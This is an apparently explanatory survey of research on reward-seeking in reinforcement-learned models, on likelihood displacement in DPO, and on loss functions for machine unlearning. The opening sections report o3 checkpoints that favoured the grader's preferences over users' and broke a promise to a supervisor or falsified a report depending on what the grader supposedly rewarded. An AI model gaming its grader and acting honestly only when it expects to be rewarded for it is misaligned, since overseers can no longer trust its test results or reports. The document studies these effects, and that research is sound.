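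The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If $R_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses a style that its grader supposedly prefers, and $R_2$ is the rate at which the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

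$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe the preferences of both the grader and the users, because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users share it. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe them or might recognize that it is being tested.

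Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to imperfect training, and the unmodified model already leaned towards the grader. Changes between checkpoints are therefore better evidence than the result from any single checkpoint.

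They then measured four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so better absorption of the documents does not fully explain the increase. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

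In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

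The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion didn't make it more dishonest. The large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its promise even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. If honest behaviour depends this much on what the model thinks the grader rewards, good test results may not carry over to situations where it expects no grader.

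Models trained to exploit their tests also shifted more towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 4, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find that the training made it a reward seeker. Olmo 3 differs from the model in the original experiment in too many ways to say why the results differed.

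### Why reward-seeking might spread

A trait can spread in training without anyone rewarding it directly, as long as answers with the trait score better on average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In a simplified update that multiplies each answer's probability by its reward $r$ and rescales the total to 1, the average level of a trait $s$ changes by

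$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

Suppose 10 percent of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 50 percent of the time. Their share rises to 11.8 percent after one update and about 81 percent after 20. If no answers have the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, the equation closely tracked how the traits changed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives another formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

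More varied training might favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on every kind of task, while a task-specific trick helps on only one. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking wins out if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Rubric-based training adds variety by extending reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer key. The toy model may also explain the result on Olmo 3, since reward-seeking would have little chance to spread in a model that rarely reasons about graders at the start and trains on few kinds of task.

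## Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on raters' comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to RLHF, which is often unstable. With DPO, the chatbot doesn't write any answers during training, so the method takes less computing power, and many developers have adopted it. The prompt-injection defences described earlier use DPO's loss or a modified version of it. But this loss is also a surrogate, and it can improve while the chatbot gets worse.

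### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the policy that maximizes RLHF's KL-penalized reward, with penalty weight $\beta$ and starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. The next step is to solve for the reward:

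$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and take the negative log-probability of the raters' choices:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

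A developer can compute this from the probabilities that the two models give to the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$.

### How the loss can fall as the preferred response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Training can widen this difference by making the preferred response more likely, but also by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The table shows three possible results of training on one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$.

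| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.616 |
| Result B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.616 |
| Result C | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9989 | 0.616 |

In result A, the log-ratios are $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ and $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. Their difference is 1.61, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.161) = 0.616$. The other two results have the same difference and so the same loss. In A and C, the freed probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

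In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during training. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Real preference data don't determine the unique best policy described in the derivation. They would if they compared every possible response with every other, because the loss would then fix all the ratios between the responses' probabilities. But a typical dataset compares only two responses per prompt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, in which two raters compare the first two and disagree about which is better. If the starting policy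 gives these two the same probability, every policy that keeps them equal minimizes the loss, including policies that give nearly all the probability to the third.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the compared responses. If some other response has a reward at least as high as theirs, every optimal policy for that objective gives each compared response at most $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of its starting probability. DPO training can end at such a policy, but it doesn't have to.

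### Training a model to refuse made it comply

Razin and colleagues first trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over several runs. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five training steps, but by step 25 nearly all the gains had gone to versions of "no" with a space in front. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained the most.

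Their explanation uses the vectors from which a model computes each token's score. Training on a one-word pair favours other tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. When those two vectors are similar, subtracting them removes most of the meaning they share. Suppose the preferred token "No" is $(1, 0)$ and the rejected token "Never" is $(1.2, 1)$, where the first number represents negation. The difference is $(-0.2, -1)$. If "Yes" is $(-1, 0)$ and "Nope" is $(1, 0)$, their inner products with the difference are 0.2 and −0.2, so training raises the score of "Yes" relative to "Nope".

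The same thing can happen with whole refusals. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each model write two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70 percent of the pairs were two refusals.

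DPO training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent on the training prompts, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. In one case, Llama had written two nearly identical refusals to help promote a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the promotional email.

The training didn't aim to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. The size of the drop may depend on the settings, since the researchers used the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss.

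### Similar responses and the CHES score

A gradient step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. For a small step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A training step lowers the preferred response's log-probability if $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions. For example, if $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −3 (times the step size). Both responses become less likely, but the loss still falls because the rejected response's log-probability drops more. Dropping the preferred response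 from the loss gives negative preference optimization, an unlearning loss covered in the next section.

Razin and colleagues derived a similar measure from a model's hidden embeddings, the internal representations from which it predicts each next token. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

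$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each embedding freely, which is not true of a real network, so the evidence for the score is mainly experimental. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs, each group with a different score. The preferred responses' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

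They then adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5 percent of refusal-training pairs that scored lowest, about 18 pairs. The table compares this with other remedies on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The supervised term is an extra loss that directly rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability.

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses | Refusal rate |
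|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −48.1 | Fell from 74.4% to 33.4% |
| All pairs, with a supervised term | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| One refusal and one non-refusal per pair, labelled by people | +24.9 | Did not fall |

After filtering, the preferred refusals still became far less likely, but the model refused more often, presumably because the probability moved to other refusals. The supervised term reversed this likelihood displacement but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. A developer therefore can't judge the harm from the preferred responses' likelihood alone and needs to sample new responses from the trained model.

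Filtering also discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score high, so keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal might achieve much of the same benefit without computing the score.

### Over-optimization in direct methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results still get worse with too much optimization. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. They compared DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summary to be better than the one in the dataset.

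As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. With a loose limit on divergence, most runs peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump shape more than the exact formula. The win rates come from a single judge model, and no human checked its judgments.

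One likely reason for IPO's advantage is that the DPO loss has no finite optimum on a pair where all the votes agree. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of $\beta$, and most datasets contain only one vote per pair. IPO instead penalizes the squared distance from a fixed gap:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

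With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 5, and going past it raises the loss. The target still constrains only a difference, so IPO doesn't prevent displacement. In the refusal experiment, IPO lowered the preferred responses' log-probability more than DPO did.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards was a useful guide to the win rate among models of the same size. Some displacement may even be unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses before DPO. If it then produces responses with the same distribution, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is

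$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers it. In the experiments, as the preferred responses became less likely, win rates rose and then fell. But fine-tuning can't be the whole cause of displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it in models that had not been fine-tuned first.

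### When unlimited data would not help

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, identify a way DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect optimizer. DPO finds the correct policy if the model can represent the reward behind the raters' choices. Otherwise, it fits the closest reward the model can represent, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

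In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform starting policy, the loss is lowest near $\theta = 1$, where the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1.00 to 0.85. RLHF with a correct reward model would instead lower $\theta$, making B more likely.

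A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but it still can't adjust every response independently. Nobody has measured how much this limits DPO in practice. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable variables to the loss to make up for rewards the model can't represent. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

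### Attempts to repair displacement

Later work has found displacement in other settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the preferred and rejected responses can both become less likely in a model with 410 million parameters, and *LeanPO* (2025) discusses the problem in models that process video. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that displacement also occurs because training on one pair changes the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs.

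The simplest way to keep the preferred response's likelihood from falling is still to add a supervised term to the loss. Training with such a term largely prevented the fall in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), but the paper had no comparison run without it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs of near-identical responses as weak evidence about what people want, instead of applying the DPO loss to them.

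Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence, which is built from the function $t \log t$, where $t is a response's new probability divided by its starting one. That function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, which is where the 37 percent figure above comes from. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In effect, it replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/t$ for each response, so the penalty strengthens as a response becomes less likely. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

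Their condition is necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement. With $\beta = 0.1$, SquaredPO's loss is 0.11 for result A in the table of three results and 0.61 for result B. The loss therefore favours result A, in which the preferred response became less likely, so any protection against displacement has to come from the path that training takes.

These repairs may also do little for ordinary performance. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the accuracy of DPO and 19 variants on school maths problems, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, including two designed to keep the preferred response likely. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Li didn't measure displacement or refusals, so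 the result doesn't show that the repairs fail at their main purpose.

### Where DPO works as intended

DPO's surrogate is most reliable when the two responses differ in the behaviour that training is meant to change and training stops early. In the refusal experiment, the human-labelled pairs meet the first condition, and the preferred responses became more likely.

Tasks with checkable answers can also supply clear contrasts between right and wrong answers. In Li's tests, DPO raised accuracy on the maths problems at all four model sizes, for example from 31.2 to 49.1 percent at 1.5 billion parameters and from 75.8 to 83.9 percent at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions did better than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (54.4 percent) but worse at 7 billion (76.4 percent). *Sequent-Prover* (2026) used DPO to train models for formal logical reasoning and found it more reliable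 than supervised fine-tuning at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The gain was mainly in consistency, as the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems. At 4 billion parameters, both solved 7,213 problems at least once, while DPO alone solved another 25 and supervised fine-tuning alone another 8.

DPO can fail even when answers can be checked. Razin and colleagues note that several earlier studies found that DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning. Few responses to a maths problem are correct, so when training lowers the probability of a correct solution, the lost probability will usually go to a wrong one.

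## Loss functions for removing knowledge from a model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove particular data or knowledge while keeping the rest. Unlearning methods deliberately lower the probability of selected responses, which DPO sometimes does to good responses by accident. Lowering a probability is easy, but stopping at the right level is harder, and a low probability does not show that the knowledge has been removed from the parameters.

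### The retrained model as the ideal

Developers divide the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. An unlearning method should reach parameters $\hat\theta$ that give about the same model as retraining on the retain set alone, for much less computation:

$$\hat\theta \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm. A retrained model would still give the forgotten answers some probability. If the forget set contains a record that a certain patient lives in Leeds, a model that never saw the record might still guess Leeds one time in a hundred. A model that can never answer "Leeds" therefore doesn't match the retrained model, and the missing answer could reveal what the developer removed.

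Researchers can rarely compare a large language model with its retrained version. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining usually costs too much and that outside auditors can't get the training data. Researchers therefore aim for a looser goal, which is that the model no longer memorizes the forget set and keeps all its other content.

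Removing a hazardous ability is a different problem, because the ability doesn't come from a fixed list of training examples. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. For biology, their forget set was a collection of research papers that stood in for the whole subject. A model retrained without those papers might still learn the same things from other sources, so it could not serve as the standard for success. They instead aimed to reduce the model's hazardous knowledge to a novice's level, which they measured with multiple-choice questions.

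Both problems usually lead to a loss of the same form, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta; D \setminus D_f)$$

The retain loss is often ordinary cross-entropy on data to keep, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

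### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It raises the cross-entropy there, which is the same as minimizing

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the examples it should forget, with the aim of reversing the gradient descent that trained the model on them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, argues that ascent on part of the data does not reverse training, because the result of training depends on the path it took.

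The loss also keeps improving after the model reaches the goal. Suppose a model gives a fact a probability of 0.9, and a model that never saw the fact would give it 0.01. Gradient ascent should stop at 0.01, where the cross-entropy is 4.6, but a probability of 0.000001 has a cross-entropy of 13.8 and so scores better. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the cross-entropy has no upper limit.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) gives the slope of this loss with respect to the correct token's raw score as $1 - p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. In the example, the slope rises from 0.10 at the start to 0.99 at the goal, so gradient ascent pushes about ten times harder on a fact the model has already forgotten than on one it knows well.

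Because the same parameters serve many purposes, the extra updates damage the model's other abilities. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can make weights and gradients grow without bound. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, a model trained this way without a retain loss scored 0.000 on general utility and produced noise. Such a collapse can look like perfect forgetting. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that still revealed about 87 percent of its planted secrets after light unlearning. At the next setting, four times as high, it scored zero on all 360 probes, but that result doesn't show whether the secrets were still stored.

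A developer could stop gradient ascent early, but the best time to stop is hard to find. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can fine-tune one model on all of them and, for comparison, a "retrained" model on only those to be kept. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse, with or without a retain loss. The best stopping time varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

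One remedy is a loss with a built-in limit. *BLADE* (2026) raises the model's uncertainty about the next token until it reaches a chosen threshold, after which the gradient is exactly zero. This prevents runaway updates, but to choose the threshold, the developer still has to guess how uncertain a model that never saw the data would be.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the DPO loss without a preferred response. It treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected one, and compares its probability with the original model's, $p_0$:

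$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$W = \frac{2\, p_\theta^\beta}{p_\theta^\beta + p_0^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. The table continues the example of a fact with a one-token answer. The "push" is the slope with respect to that token's raw score.

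| Probability of the fact | Cross-entropy | Push, gradient ascent | Push, NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ | Push, NPO with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (start) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 (goal) | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

With a small $\beta$, the gradient weight for a single token falls slowly as the token becomes less likely, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. The weight falls faster for longer answers because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If each of 20 tokens becomes ten times less likely, the weight is about 0.02 even at $\beta = 0.1$.

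Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier with few and nearly unrelated forget examples, the distance from the original parameters grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The NPO loss is still lowest when the answer's probability is zero, so NPO has the same specification gap as gradient ascent, but it gives the developer much longer to stop training.

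This made a large difference on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues ran a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's outputs differed from the retrained model's, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only the NPO methods passed when forgetting 5 percent of the authors. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the retain loss, NPO could forget 90 percent.

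Adding a moderate retain loss also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent answers with the wrong details. A model that had never read about the authors would answer in much the same way.

NPO does not always avoid collapse. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) omits it from the TOFU results because the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model tended to collapse when trained with it.

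### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. It grew out of CUT, a method in the WMDP paper. CUT compared the model's activations after "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic, then pushed activations on the forget set in the novice direction. On a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent.

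According to the project's notes, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, the researchers replaced CUT in April 2024 with the simpler RMU, which performed similarly. RMU has no novice direction. It draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 before training, keeps it fixed, and pulls all activations on the forget set towards a multiple of it:

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\big\|^2$$

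Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the new and original models at one chosen layer, $D_r$ is the retain data, and $c$ sets how far the target lies from zero. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a version in which each entry of $u$ is drawn between 0 and 1, and the vector is then scaled to length 1. The target contains no information about the subject, yet it works about as well as the novice direction. This suggests that CUT, too, may have succeeded mainly by disrupting the activations.

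If the activations for every forget-set token match the target exactly, later layers receive the same vector whatever the question was, so the model must respond to all forget-set questions alike. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) makes this point, argues that unlearning doesn't require so much, and proposes removing only the information in the activations that helps predict the next token. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show that random steering makes the model less confident in the tokens it generates, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU worked less well in middle and later layers, and improved it by scaling the target to the size of the original activations.

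CUT can do all this without removing the knowledge from the model. Its training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, so the other layers keep their original parameters. If those layers hold the facts, a small change that stops the scrambling could bring the answers back. When Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge in the CUT models, simple classifiers that read the activations did only slightly better than guessing, and an automated prompt attack on one question per subject still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. These results show that the disruption is thorough while it lasts, but not how easily further training can remove it. A later LessWrong analysis concluded, in the words of its title, that "Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow."

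### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind shallow forgetting. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or leave it unchanged and train another neuron to subtract 5. The output is the same in both cases, so a loss computed on the output is the same too. But in the second case, anything that disturbs the subtracting neuron restores the answer.

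They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer $y$ as its activation $h_i$ times the slope of the answer's probability:

$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it suppresses the answer. The researchers compared these values before and after a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model underwent unlearning of facts about celebrities. For most methods, suppression grew considerably more than support shrank. They call the new suppressing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

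A further test measured how often the model favoured the right answer over a random wrong one at each layer. A model without the knowledge would favour the right answer half the time. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the rate in layers 18 to 27 was only about 20 percent. Always choosing the answer the model didn't favour would be right about 80 percent of the time, so the model must still have been using the fact to avoid the right answer.

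Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty for changes in the negative influences, so that training has to reduce the positive ones. The table shows how much Llama 3.2 recovered after brief retraining on 10 percent of the forgotten questions, measured on the rest. The celebrity scores are accuracy on multiple-choice questions with three options. The TOFU scores measure word overlap with the right answer, and mismatched answers score 19.7.

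| Unlearning method | Celebrities, after retraining | TOFU, before retraining | TOFU, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 48.1 | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.0 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 17.8 | 31.8 |

The celebrity test included only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so every method started from zero. Guessing would bring the score to about 33 percent, so NPO's 18.3 is not evidence of hidden knowledge, but the scores for gradient ascent and RMU are. RMU's score on TOFU returned almost to the original model's 90.4. SSIUU recovered least, which supports the explanation, although its TOFU score still rose well above the score for a mismatched answer.

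### Changes in the directions that are easiest to reverse

In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues proposed another mechanism in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the forget set, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

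Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. To see which changes lasted, Xiao and colleagues retrained the model on part of the forget set and measured how much of the change along each component $v_k$ was undone:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

The vectors $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. A value of 1 means retraining completely reversed the change. The value often exceeded 0.9 for dominant components but was much lower for minor ones.

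In a simplified linear model of training, the fraction of a component's change that retraining recovers is approximately $1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T}$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 95 percent of its change, a component with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3 percent.

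Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. Its effect depends on which techniques it is combined with. The original model scored 57.6 percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. After unlearning with RMU and then retraining, the model scored 54.6 percent, and adding MCU lowered this only to 53.9 percent. The best results came from combining MCU with a loss that makes certain layers' outputs perpendicular to their original values and a filter that removes dominant directions from the gradient. With this combination, retraining raised accuracy from 25.9 to 31.6 percent, compared with a rise from 20.2 to 37.2 percent when MCU was left out.

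Part of the 17-point rise without MCU is a return to guessing, because 20.2 percent is below the 25 percent expected from chance, so the final accuracies are a fairer comparison. In a control experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of other components instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy after retraining was 36.9 percent when they removed middle-ranking components and 37.6 percent when they removed random ones. This is good evidence that the choice of components matters, but MCU's small effect on plain RMU suggests that this choice is only part of the explanation. The two mechanisms are compatible, since suppressing neurons could act mainly along dominant components, but neither study tested this.

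### Forget sets that do not match what the model knows

Even a perfect forget loss would fail if applied to the wrong data. Someone who asks a company to delete their personal information can't see which details its model has memorized, so the request may omit some of those details and include others the model never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know*.

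The experiment used 15 questions about each of 20 TOFU authors, split into three equal groups. The model had learned the answers to the first two groups but not the third. Only one of the learned groups was in the forget request. The experiment ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once with a request for that group alone and once with the third group added. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers, which started above 0.99 in all three rows.

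| Facts | Request covers known facts only | Request adds facts the model never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Known, same authors, not requested | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Other authors, to be kept | 0.66 | 0.41 |

With the narrower request, the omitted facts became only slightly less likely than facts about unrelated authors. Their decline was therefore general damage, and forgetting some facts about a person did not carry over to the rest. Adding unknown facts to the request hardly improved forgetting but caused much more damage. Training for too long does not fully explain this, because after 36 steps the requested facts stood at 0.44 under the narrower request and 0.41 under the broader one, while the facts to be kept stood at 0.75 and 0.49.

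Kim and colleagues explain the damage with gradients. For a small step, the loss on the retained facts rises in proportion to the inner product of their gradient with the forget set's gradient. This product was much larger for unknown facts than for known ones. That fits the slope of $1 - p$, which makes gradient ascent push hardest on answers that are already unlikely. NPO has the same problem at the start of training, because its weight compares the model with its original state and so is 1 for every fact, known or unknown.

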